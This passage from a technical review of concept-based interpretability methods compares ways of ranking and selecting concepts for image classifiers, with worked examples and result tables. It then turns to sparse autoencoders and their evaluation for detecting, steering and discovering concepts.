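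Two results in their data are relevant to this assumption. Removing a smile or bushy eyebrows never made the classifier rate a woman attractive, so redrawing a face probably doesn't often change the rating by itself. But adding a beard shadow to women made the classifier rate 13.9 percent of them attractive. The researchers list no score for removing a beard shadow from women, presumably because almost none had one. If so, the generator must have learned beard shadows mainly from men, and it may have changed other features when it added them to women.

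A control could separate these effects by redrawing every face without changing any concept and counting how often the rating switches. The count would show how much of each score comes from the generator. Until that is done, there is a stronger case for including the noses in the vocabulary, because both methods give the same direction of effect for them and their sufficiency scores are well above those for the doubtful changes. The evidence for eyebrows is too contradictory to decide whether to keep them.

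### Comparing scores with the effect of masking

Tokas and colleagues compared several scores with a common standard. They trained three image classifiers on CelebA to predict whether a person was attractive and whether the person was male, and used 26 other attributes as concepts. They also trained the three on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, with 20 classes and 103 concepts. For the standard, which they call ground truth, they blacked out each concept in up to 100 images and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. The concept outlines came from existing annotations for CelebA and from an automatic segmentation tool for COCO-Stuff.

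They then measured how well each method's ranking agreed with this standard. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship. They also tested PCBM, which trains a bottleneck model to imitate the network and uses the weights of that model's last layer as importance scores. The table includes the version of PCBM that finds concepts with SigLIP.

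| Dataset and network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | PCBM with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.163 |
| COCO-Stuff, ViT-B/16 | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek had the highest correlation in every case, but its correlations on COCO-Stuff are low for a method that someone might use to discard concepts. Correlations also varied by task, which the averages don't show. For ResNet-18 on CelebA, TCAV reached 0.478 for attractiveness and only 0.160 for gender, while Hide and Seek reached 0.702 and 0.528. With 26 concepts per task, chance alone can easily change a rank correlation by 0.2, so the smaller gaps on CelebA are uncertain.

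The comparison on COCO-Stuff was harder for TCAV because it learned its directions from Broden images, while Hide and Seek searched COCO-Stuff's own validation images. Directions learned from one image collection often fit another badly, and Tokas and colleagues had to exclude 27 Broden concepts because the labels were wrong. On CelebA, both methods used CelebA images. Hide and Seek still did better than TCAV there even when it searched other collections of faces, with correlations of 0.571 and 0.463 for ResNet-18.

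The researchers also chose some of Hide and Seek's settings by checking which gave the best agreement with the same ground truth. Using between 15 and 100 photographs changed the CelebA correlation by only about 0.02. The choice of image-and-text model mattered much more. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP lowered the best correlation to 0.409, still above TCAV's but much closer to it.

A more basic objection is that the ground truth resembles the method. Both cover part of an image and measure the fall in probability, so they share any error that masking causes. If a network reacts to a black patch because it has never seen one, the reaction will inflate the hidden concept's importance in both. If covering the mouth hides lipstick as well as a smile, both scores for "smiling" will include the effect of the lipstick. The correlations therefore mainly test whether Hide and Seek finds suitable images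 and covers the right area. They don't show that masking measures importance better than sensitivity or redrawing does.

Tokas and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran an experiment that doesn't use the masked ground truth. They added a coloured block to a fixed position in some training images, with a different colour for each class, so a network could recognise the class from the block alone. They trained separate classifiers with the block in 0 to 100 percent of the images, in steps of 10. The more often the block appeared, the more the classifiers relied on it and the worse they did on images without it. A good method should therefore give real concepts, such as smiling, smaller scores as the block becomes more common.

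Hide and Seek's average score for the real concepts followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The SigLIP version of PCBM had correlations of 0.66 on CelebA and −0.63 on COCO-Stuff. The appendix is inconsistent about what the researchers correlated with the scores. It is accuracy on images without the block in the text, but the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on images with the block in the table's caption. Both measures fall as the network relies more on the block, so a positive correlation means the same thing either way.

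This experiment partly answers the objection, because the researchers controlled how strongly each network could rely on the block. But it favors methods that measure how much the output changes. Covering a smile will hardly change the output of a network that relies almost entirely on the block, so any masking score will shrink. TCAV scores don't necessarily shrink with the effects, because TCAV counts only the direction of each effect.

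The experiment also averages the scores of all the real concepts, so it cannot show whether a method ranks them correctly. A method could pass while ranking smiling above gray hair in a network that relies mostly on gray hair. Choosing a vocabulary depends on this ranking. A stronger test would plant several shortcuts of known strength in the training images and check whether each method ranks them by strength.

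## Cutting a long list to a short one

Erasing concepts or redrawing images takes too long to try on thousands of candidates and their combinations, so researchers first shorten the list with faster methods. They remove near-duplicates, rank the remaining concepts and keep only the highest-ranked ones. Ideally, they then check the short list on images they didn't use to choose it.

### From 13,000 words to 150

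*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* describes such a procedure. The researchers began with the roughly 13,000 words that appear most often in the captions of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They kept only the words in CoreWordNet, a dictionary of words with well-defined meanings, which removed words such as "the" and "in". If the CLIP embeddings of two words had a cosine similarity above 0.9, they dropped the less frequent word. They also dropped words too similar to the name of a class. About 1,500 words remained.

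Removing near-duplicates can lose information. A direction with a similarity of 0.9 to another still has a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, which the network may use. Dropping the less common word of every similar pair can also remove too much. Suppose A is more common than B, B is more common than C, and the similarity is 0.91 both between A and B and between B and C. The rule removes both B and C, although A and C may have a similarity of only 0.66. Comparing each word only with those already kept avoids this.

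The filter for class names also lets closely related words through. For a network that recognises cars, the explanations that applied to the most images included "taxi" and "civic", presumably the car model. A reader learns little from being told that the network classified an image as a car because it shows a taxi.

To rank the 1,500 words, the researchers averaged the absolute activation strength of each one over a set of images, separately for each network. They then used a size test to decide how many to keep. It erases every concept on the list at once and measures

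α = (images whose predicted class changes) / (all images)

If the prediction stays the same, the network must be relying on something the list doesn't cover. An analyst chooses a value of α and takes the shortest list that reaches it.

The researchers ran the test on RIVAL10, a collection of about 20,000 photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects. One of their classifiers was zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class whose name has the embedding most similar to the image's. It gave these results:

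| Ranking | Concepts kept | Share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation strength | 50 | 0.875 with LEACE, below 0.5 with Ortho and SpLiCE |
| Activation strength | 150 | at least 0.75 with all three erasure methods |
| Word frequency | 150 | below 0.375 with two of the three methods |
| Word frequency | 650 | 0.75 |

They chose 150 concepts for CLIP, 300 for a ResNet18 network and 200 for a VGG19 network. CLIP's highest values of α came from lists of 250 or more concepts, but those lists would have taken longer to search for explanations. A list of 150 concepts has 11,175 pairs, and a list of 1,500 has 1,124,250.

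For 700 images and 150 to 300 concepts, checking every concept and every pair of concepts took 1.5 to 2 hours with Ortho or SpLiCE. With LEACE, it took nearly 2 hours for 150 concepts and about 10 hours for 500. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, 1,500 concepts would take about 90 hours. A search that used the explanations already found to choose what to try next took 5 to 10 minutes with Ortho or SpLiCE, but the researchers stopped it after 250 steps, so it could miss explanations. Checking whether the explanations found for one image also held for the others took another five hours on average with Ortho and two with SpLiCE.

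### What the size test leaves open

A change in the prediction might come from losing the listed concepts or from losing a large part of the embedding. Erasing the same number of random directions would help distinguish these causes, but the study reports only a comparison with word frequency.

The control matters because CLIP's embeddings have only 512 dimensions. Ortho erases a list by removing everything its directions span. Any 512 linearly independent directions span the entire space, so erasing them leaves a vector of zeros for every image, whatever words the directions stand for. The classifier must then give every image the same class, which would change 90 percent of predictions if there were ten equally common classes. A list of 650 random directions would therefore pass the test under Ortho. A list of 150 random directions would remove about 29 percent of the embedding's squared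 length on average, but nobody has reported how many predictions that would change.

The ranking also has a built-in advantage. If the concept directions are perpendicular, erasing them reduces the embedding's squared length by the sum of their squared activations. Choosing the most strongly activated directions therefore removes the most from the embedding, whether or not the network uses them. A fair control would use meaningless directions that are as strongly activated as the real ones.

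Some of the resulting explanations add to the doubt. The VGG19 network classified satellite images of land, but its word list also came from captions of everyday photographs. For images that it correctly labelled "annual crop", keeping the word "modest" while erasing the other 199 preserved the prediction in 96 percent of cases. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" were among the leading explanations for the same class. The networks may respond to these directions, but the words attached to them don't describe what the images show.

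The study also does not report using separate images for the size test. This is a smaller problem because the researchers estimated only a ranking and had many images. Someone choosing concepts from a few hundred medical scans would need the separate check more.

The final explanations cover only images whose predictions changed when the researchers erased the whole list. They report that ten or fewer explanations covered all of these images in most cases, but this result excludes the images on which the vocabulary had failed.

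### Why strong activation is not importance

Activation strength measures how strongly a concept is present in the network's representation, not whether the output depends on it. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction on four networks that locate objects in images. They treated each channel, the grid of activations from one filter, as a concept, then switched channels off one after another and measured how far the output fell.

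| Order in which channels were switched off | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average activation first | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Highest gradient score first | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest relevance first | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |

The relevance score estimates each channel's contribution by tracing the output back through the network. Both relevance and the gradient did better than activation for every network, because a channel can be strongly active without contributing to the output. In a photograph of a horse and its rider, for example, channels that respond to the rider are strongly active, but many of them contribute nothing to detecting the horse.

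Averaging over images is also a problem because it favours common concepts. Suppose a hospital tag has an activation strength of 0.5 in 2 percent of X-rays and 0 in the rest, giving an average of 0.01. A faint background tone with a strength of 0.05 in every image averages 0.05 and ranks higher, even if the network ignores the tone and relies on the tag whenever it appears.

Gradient scores take little more computation than activation strengths. One backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient for an image, and each concept then needs only one dot product between its direction and that gradient. Saving computation is therefore not a good reason to rank by activation strength alone.

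### Why concepts have to be tested together

Scoring concepts one at a time, as the insertion and occlusion scores described earlier do, can miss concepts that interact, which can lead to a poor short list. Suppose a network's score for "harbour" rises by 4 if an image contains a boat, a mast or both. It rises by another 4 if the image contains both a crane and water, and by 1 if it contains sky. An image with all five concepts scores 9.

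| Concept | Fall when removed alone | Rise when added alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mast | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Crane | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Water | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of three concepts, ranking by removal gives crane, water and sky, which together score 5. Ranking by addition gives boat, mast and sky, which also score 5. The best three are boat, crane and water, which score 8.

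The last column gives Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. A concept's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that concept is added, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. The values always sum to the total, here 9, and a concept that matters only in combination still gets credit. But they don't show which concepts belong together. Boat, mast, crane and water tie for first place, yet picking just boat, mast and crane gives a score of only 4.

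Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 150 concepts, an exact calculation would have to consider 2^150 combinations. A researcher can sample random orderings of the concepts instead, but each ordering takes 150 evaluations per image, so a thousand orderings take 150,000.

A simple alternative is to remove the least useful concept, recalculate all the scores and repeat. In the harbour example, removing the mast loses nothing, but the boat's score then becomes 4. Sky is now the least useful concept, and removing it leaves the best three. Cutting a list from 150 concepts to 8 this way takes 11,289 evaluations per image, and starting from 1,500 would take about 1.13 million. Starting with an empty list and adding one concept at a time takes fewer evaluations but would fail here. It would add sky after the boat, because crane and water each add nothing alone.

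Real networks have the same kind of redundancy. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* found that for 24 percent of its deer photographs, CLIP's prediction changed only when Ortho erased all four of the concepts "wildlife", "hunting", "rack" and "forest". A ranking based on erasing one concept at a time would have given all four a score of zero for these images. Yet "hunting" alone preserved the prediction in 74 percent of the deer photographs when Ortho erased every other concept.

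How redundant the concepts seem depends on the method used to erase them. Erasing only "hunting" with LEACE changed the prediction in 58 percent of the deer photographs. When LEACE erases a concept, it also removes information that accompanies that concept, whereas Ortho is designed to preserve the other concepts' scores.

Concepts can also work against each other, so restoring an erased concept can turn the network away from its original prediction. To save time, the researchers assumed this would never happen. They tested the assumption by taking sets of concepts that were enough to preserve a prediction and restoring up to ten random others. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network and the class.

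### Choosing concepts that add something new

Some selection methods penalise a concept for repeating information that others already provide. Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, used this idea for traffic signs. Their network predicts both the sign and its concepts, such as "red" or "circle", and reports an error if the two don't match. A concept can expose a mistake only if one of the two confused signs has it and the other doesn't. For a concept found on m of N kinds of sign, the share of possible confusions that it can expose is

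importance = 2m(N − m) / (N(N − 1))

A concept's similarity score is the average overlap between the confusions it exposes and those that each other concept exposes. The overlap between two concepts is the number of confusions that both expose divided by the number that at least one exposes. A concept's overall score is its importance divided by its similarity score.

For example, of the four signs "no passing", "end of no passing", "no vehicles" and "end of speed limit 80", two show a pair of cars, two contain red, and the two without red have diagonal lines. Each of these three concepts has an importance of 2·2·2/(4·3) = 2/3. Red and diagonal lines expose exactly the same confusions, so their overlap is 1. Each has an overlap of 1/3 with the cars. The similarity scores are therefore 1/3 for the cars and 2/3 for the other two, which gives overall scores of 2 for the cars and 1 for each of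 the others.

On a dataset with 43 kinds of sign, the five highest-scoring of 12 concepts were "circle", "triangle", "black", "number 0" and "red". With these five and a second, ordinary classifier, the system detected just over 92 percent of errors on images altered to fool it. With all 12 concepts, it detected 92.1 percent. Two ordinary classifiers without concepts detected 80.5 percent.

A weakness of the method is that it calculates every score once, before choosing any concepts. In the small example, red and diagonal lines are both penalised for their overlap, but once red is on the list, the score for diagonal lines doesn't fall to zero as it should. The scores also come from a table of which signs have which concepts, so they measure how well a concept separates the signs but not whether a network uses it.

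LaBo, the method that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, updates the score after each choice. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, another language model splits them into short phrases, and LaBo selects up to 50 phrases per class. It looks for the set C that maximises

F(C) = a · Σ D(c) + b · Σ max sim(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts. D(c) is high when CLIP associates concept c with only a few classes. The second sum runs over every candidate s and adds up each candidate's similarity to the closest chosen concept, so this sum is high when the chosen concepts represent the whole list well. The weights a and b set the balance between the two sums.

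Suppose the candidates are "brown feathers", "brown plumage" and "hooked beak". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to "hooked beak". Choosing "brown feathers" gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.1. Adding "brown plumage" raises coverage by only 0.1, while adding "hooked beak" raises it by 0.8.

Functions like F are called submodular, which means that a concept adds less to the score as the list grows. If adding a concept also never lowers the score, picking the best concept at each step gives at least 63 percent of the highest possible score. Because a concept can't add more when others are already on the list, LaBo can avoid redundant concepts but can't reward pairs like the crane and the water, which are more useful together than separately.

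Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting concepts on 11 datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Selection method | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the class | 54.6% | 84.9% |
| Random | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| Coverage only | 59.7% | 85.6% |
| D(c) only | 61.0% | 85.3% |
| Both, as in LaBo | 63.0% | 85.7% |

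"Similarity to the class" is a concept's average activation strength over the images of that class. Ranking concepts by it was worse than choosing them at random, probably because the phrases most similar to a class often repeat one another. With all the training images, the methods differed by less than one point, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy is a weak measure of a long list's quality.

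More concepts also brought quickly diminishing gains. With all the training images, accuracy was 79.0 percent with one concept per class, 83.8 percent with five and 85.7 percent with fifty. However, CLIP matched the selected concepts to images less accurately than it matched randomly selected ones. When people looked at the ten images that CLIP matched most closely to each concept, they agreed that the concept applied to 14.1 percent of them, compared with 22.5 percent for randomly selected concepts. Yang and colleagues suggest that selection favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

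LaBo still chooses concepts that separate the classes, whether or not an existing network uses them. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, compare candidates with a network's own outputs instead. Each round fits the outputs as well as possible with a constant and a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The part left over is the residual R. A candidate with values c across the images then scores

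s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

and the candidate with the highest score joins the list.

For example, suppose a network's scores for "cat" on four photographs are 5, 3, 1 and −1. "Fur" and its synonym "coat" are present in the first two, and "whiskers" are present in the first and third. At the start, fur and coat both score 2.83 and whiskers score 1.41, so a fixed ranking would choose the two synonyms. Once fur is chosen, the best fit is 4, 4, 0 and 0, which leaves a residual of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Coat now scores 0 and whiskers still score 1.41. Fur and whiskers together reproduce the network's scores exactly.

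Scoring every candidate in every round would be slow, so AnyBottle first makes a shortlist. It takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the regions that influence the network but not the concepts selected so far. It then shortlists the candidates that are strongly active in those regions across many images. AnyBottle sensibly uses activation strength only to find candidates, not as the final score.

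On six image datasets, the full method needed 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than the original network. With random selection, the list grew to 231 concepts and the accuracy loss to 2.1 points. Leaving out only the preliminary filter gave 166 concepts and a loss of 0.9 points, so the filter improved the result as well as saving time. The researchers chose the final list by its accuracy on images held out from training.

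The gain from each concept is still only correlational. A concept that usually appears with whiskers would also reduce the residual, even if the network ignored it. The method is better suited to proposing a short list than to proving that the network uses each concept on it.

### False discoveries

Some irrelevant concepts pass a significance test by chance, as noted for TCAV, and on a long list they can outnumber the relevant ones that pass. Suppose 50 of 1,500 candidates really affect the output, and a test passes 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Then 40 relevant concepts and about 73 irrelevant ones will pass, so almost two-thirds of the selected concepts will be irrelevant.

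A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 1,500 concepts, 0.05 becomes about 0.00003. This makes even one false discovery unlikely but misses many weaker effects. A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong concepts among those selected.

*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) estimates how many of the selected concepts are irrelevant, whether the concepts were found with or without labels. It uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of each concept's values that are as strongly correlated with the other concepts as the original is but add no information about the output. A linear model receives the originals and the knockoffs together, and each concept's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. An irrelevant concept's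 score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false discoveries. If 40 concepts score above a threshold t and 3 score below −t, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 40 is (3 + 1)/40, or 10 percent.

Knockoffs work poorly for near-duplicates. If two concepts are almost identical, the knockoff of one has to closely resemble the other, and therefore its own original too. The model then can't distinguish the concepts from their knockoffs and may select neither concept. This is a good reason to remove near-duplicates before testing.

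Sequential tests save computing time by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Teneggi and Sulam have applied such tests, which work like a series of bets, to concepts. The researcher starts with 1 coin and, on each new image, bets half of the total that the real concept will affect the output more than a random stand-in. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The concept passes if the total reaches 20 coins, which takes at least 8 images. If the concept is irrelevant, the bet is fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can check after every image without increasing the risk of error. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent for 150 concepts, the target rises to 3,000 coins, which takes 20 straight wins. Clear cases finish early, so most of the computing time goes to the doubtful ones.

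The method of Piratla and colleagues, which pulls uncertain scores towards zero, can also change a ranking. Suppose true scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. A concept with a score of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.30 · 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.15. A concept with a score of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.02 shrinks only to 0.24, so it now ranks higher.

### Screening cheaply and confirming with changes

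Given the compute these methods need and the errors they make, the list is best shortened in two stages. Scores that take little compute should first reduce thousands of candidates to a few hundred, and tests that erase or change concepts should then be used to choose among those. The first stage should be lenient because a concept dropped there is never tested again, so the strict criteria belong in the second stage.

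A lenient screen would keep any concept that ranks high on at least one of several scores, such as its gradient score, its average activation, and its activation in the few images where it is strongest. The last score would keep a hospital tag that appears in only a few images. Random directions should go through the same screen, and concepts that score no higher than they do should be dropped. Removed synonyms should stay listed with the word that replaced them, so that the next stage can erase the whole group.

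The confirmation step should test groups of concepts as well as single ones, since the four deer concepts would each fail alone. It should also use new images, because irrelevant concepts can score well by chance. If 1,500 of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will probably be above 0.3, and it will fall back towards zero only when that concept is tested on new images. A third set of images can then measure how well the final list works.

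Dreyer and colleagues show how the stages fit together. Relevance scores, which take little compute, suggested that a detector was using dogs to find frisbees, and two experiments supported this. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent in images with dogs and had no significant effect in images without them. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee.

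Erasing a concept from a network's activations and removing it from the image don't always have the same effect. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* used an image generator to remove pairs of concepts from photographs, choosing pairs whose erasure from the activations had changed a prediction, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships. The network still gave 96 percent of the edited images their original class, and the supposedly removed concepts were still present in its activations. The researchers conclude that the network infers them from the rest of the scene. The directions may also represent more than their names suggest, with "sea" partly representing "ship". Either way, erasing the "sea" direction doesn't show what the network would predict if the sea were removed from the photograph. Where an image generator can remove concepts reliably,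 it is worth testing the last few dozen both ways.

A ranking can only select concepts that are already on the candidate list, even when the network clearly relies on something else. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method. They also track the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the selected concepts explain. If that share stops rising well below 100 percent as more concepts are selected, better selection from the same candidates is unlikely to help much, and the researcher has to look for new ones.

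## Finding candidates with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find candidate concepts that nobody thought to list, because it learns them from a network's activations. Each of the autoencoder's units, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space.

### Earlier methods without labels

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts for one class at a time. ACE cuts the class's images into segments, passes the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. It then discards segments far from the centre of their group, treats each remaining group as a concept and scores it with TCAV. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) explains that ACE can find both objects and simpler properties, such as colour and texture, because it uses several segment sizes. *ConceptExplainer*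 (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, takes 50 images per class by default. It cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into 10 groups. ACE is still in use, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it works with their faster way of computing concept directions.

ACE can find only concepts that fill a region of an image, and it puts each segment in a single group, although a patch of hair can be both gray and curly. Matrix factorisation removes the second restriction. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, cuts images into crops and puts the activations of each crop in one row of a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries that minimise

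‖A − UW‖²

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. A crop of gray, curly hair can therefore have high values for both "gray hair" and "curly hair".

A sparse autoencoder also describes activations as a sum of directions. It can learn more directions than the activations have dimensions, because each input uses only a few of them, so one autoencoder can cover a whole dataset instead of a single class. Its encoder calculates the concept values of a new input in one pass, whereas a factorisation requires solving a new fitting problem.

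### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher runs many inputs through the network up to a chosen layer and stores the activations h. The encoder turns them into a list z, which holds one activation for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations as well as it can:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b. Column j of W_dec is the direction d_j of latent j. The rebuilt activations are therefore the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

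If every latent could be active at once, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly without separating them into anything meaningful. One way to prevent this is to add an L1 penalty, which makes activity costly:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

M is the number of latents, and a larger λ makes fewer of them active. The Top-K version has no penalty. It keeps the K largest values and sets the others to 0:

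z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)), with loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for gray hair, (0, 1) for glasses and (0.6, 0.8) for gray hair and glasses together. A face has activations (3, 4). The latents can rebuild these activations exactly as 3 of gray hair and 4 of glasses, or as 5 of the combination. The L1 penalty is 7λ for the separate latents and 5λ for the combined one, so training favours the combination. Top-K with K = 1 also selects the combination if the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each of the same three directions, because the latents then get 3, 4 and 5, and Top-K keeps only the 5.

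The example also shows two side effects. Sparsity can favour a latent for a common combination over separate latents for its parts, even when a person would list the parts. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 1, lowering the combined latent from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.5. Top-K avoids this shrinkage.

### What needs no labels and what still needs a choice

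Training a sparse autoencoder requires no concept names, marked examples or class labels, but someone still has to choose the data, the layer, the number of latents and how many of them may be active. Naming the latents afterwards is a separate task.

The data matter most for finding an unexpected concept, because training does not push the autoencoder to learn a direction for something absent from its inputs. If none of the X-rays has a hospital tag, no latent will represent one. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained autoencoders on a chess network, using pairs of positions from better and worse lines of play. Some latents seemed to detect piece safety or rook threats, although neither was labeled. But Poupart concedes that how the lines were sampled may have biased what the autoencoders learned.

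Rare concepts are less likely to get a latent, even when the data include them. Suppose 2 percent of X-rays contain a hospital tag that changes the activations by a vector of squared length 4, while variations in brightness change them by a squared length of 0.5 on average. A latent for the tag can reduce the average error by at most 0.08, while one for brightness can reduce it by up to 0.5. If there is room for only one more latent, the autoencoder will learn the one for brightness, even if the network uses the tag to make its decision.

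Using more latents can capture more rare concepts, but researchers have not agreed on a number. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about a thousand because they wanted concepts specific to one dataset, and they contrast this with a language model autoencoder with about ten million. Some latents are active on too few or too many inputs to be of much use. In Poupart's autoencoder, 153 were active on fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs and 177 on more than 10 percent.

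The best level of sparsity is also disputed and may depend on the purpose. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that classifiers built on latents did better when the autoencoder allowed more latents to be active, while the total number of latents made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found signs in *Steering LLMs?* that both very sparse and less sparse autoencoders can be used to change a language model's output.

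### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, two large evaluations found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Position*, a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the evaluations tested the wrong use. In both, researchers started with a concept and used the autoencoder to detect it or to make a model express it. The paper argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that attract clicks.

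They give several reasons for the difference. The rebuilt activations can't contain more information than the originals, so a classifier that can use the originals starts with an advantage. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so prompting one to mention a concept works well. But neither a classifier nor a prompt can list concepts that nobody has specified. Mistakes also do less harm in a search for concepts, because researchers can test a proposed concept directly on new data and drop it if it fails.

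Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary classifiers. When they added classifiers based on latents to the options, they picked one for 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding these classifiers also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels contained errors.

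One reason is that a latent can be narrower than the concept it seems to represent. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering, which means changing activations so that a model's answers include a concept. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, they drew 500 concepts from the descriptions of an autoencoder's latents. Another language model wrote texts with and without each concept. For detection, simple methods such as the difference between average activations did best. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall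 score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which heavily penalises a low grade on any of them. Prompting did best at steering, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test.

Using the autoencoder's own list of concepts does not necessarily favour it, because the descriptions were generated automatically and could be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was about names of researchers. Some of the failures on the benchmark may therefore be due to incorrect descriptions.

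Jørgensen and Hansen tested this possibility by replacing the descriptions with tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent with the tag whose posts it was active on, and removed latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but still worse than prompting. Because they kept only the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each, their result shows that some latents are good for steering but doesn't show that an autoencoder has a good latent for every concept a user might request.

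### Concepts that predict clicks and party

The main evidence for the other half of the argument comes from HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues. They converted texts into embeddings of 1,536 numbers with a model from OpenAI and trained a Top-K autoencoder on them. To select latents, they fitted a weighted sum of the latents' activations to an outcome y, such as clicks, with a penalty on the weights:

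(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |β_M|)

Each row of Z holds the latents' activations for one of N texts. The penalty sets most of the weights β to exactly zero, and the researchers adjusted λ until only 20 latents had nonzero weights. GPT-4o then described each of these latents from examples of texts that activated it strongly or weakly. A smaller language model marked which new texts fitted each description, and the researchers tested whether the marks predicted the outcome. This last step doesn't use the autoencoder, so a misleading latent is likely to fail this test.

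They compared the method with three others. NLParam and HypoGeniC use language models to propose concepts, and BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many remained significant when tested together on new texts, with a correction for multiple tests.

| Method | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches and party | Cost for the speeches |
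|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs thus had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, compared with 24 for NLParam. The headlines came from a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock attracted more clicks, while those about actions that help a community attracted fewer. An earlier study had proposed five hypotheses for the same data. Together, they predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 new ones raised the AUC to 0.70.

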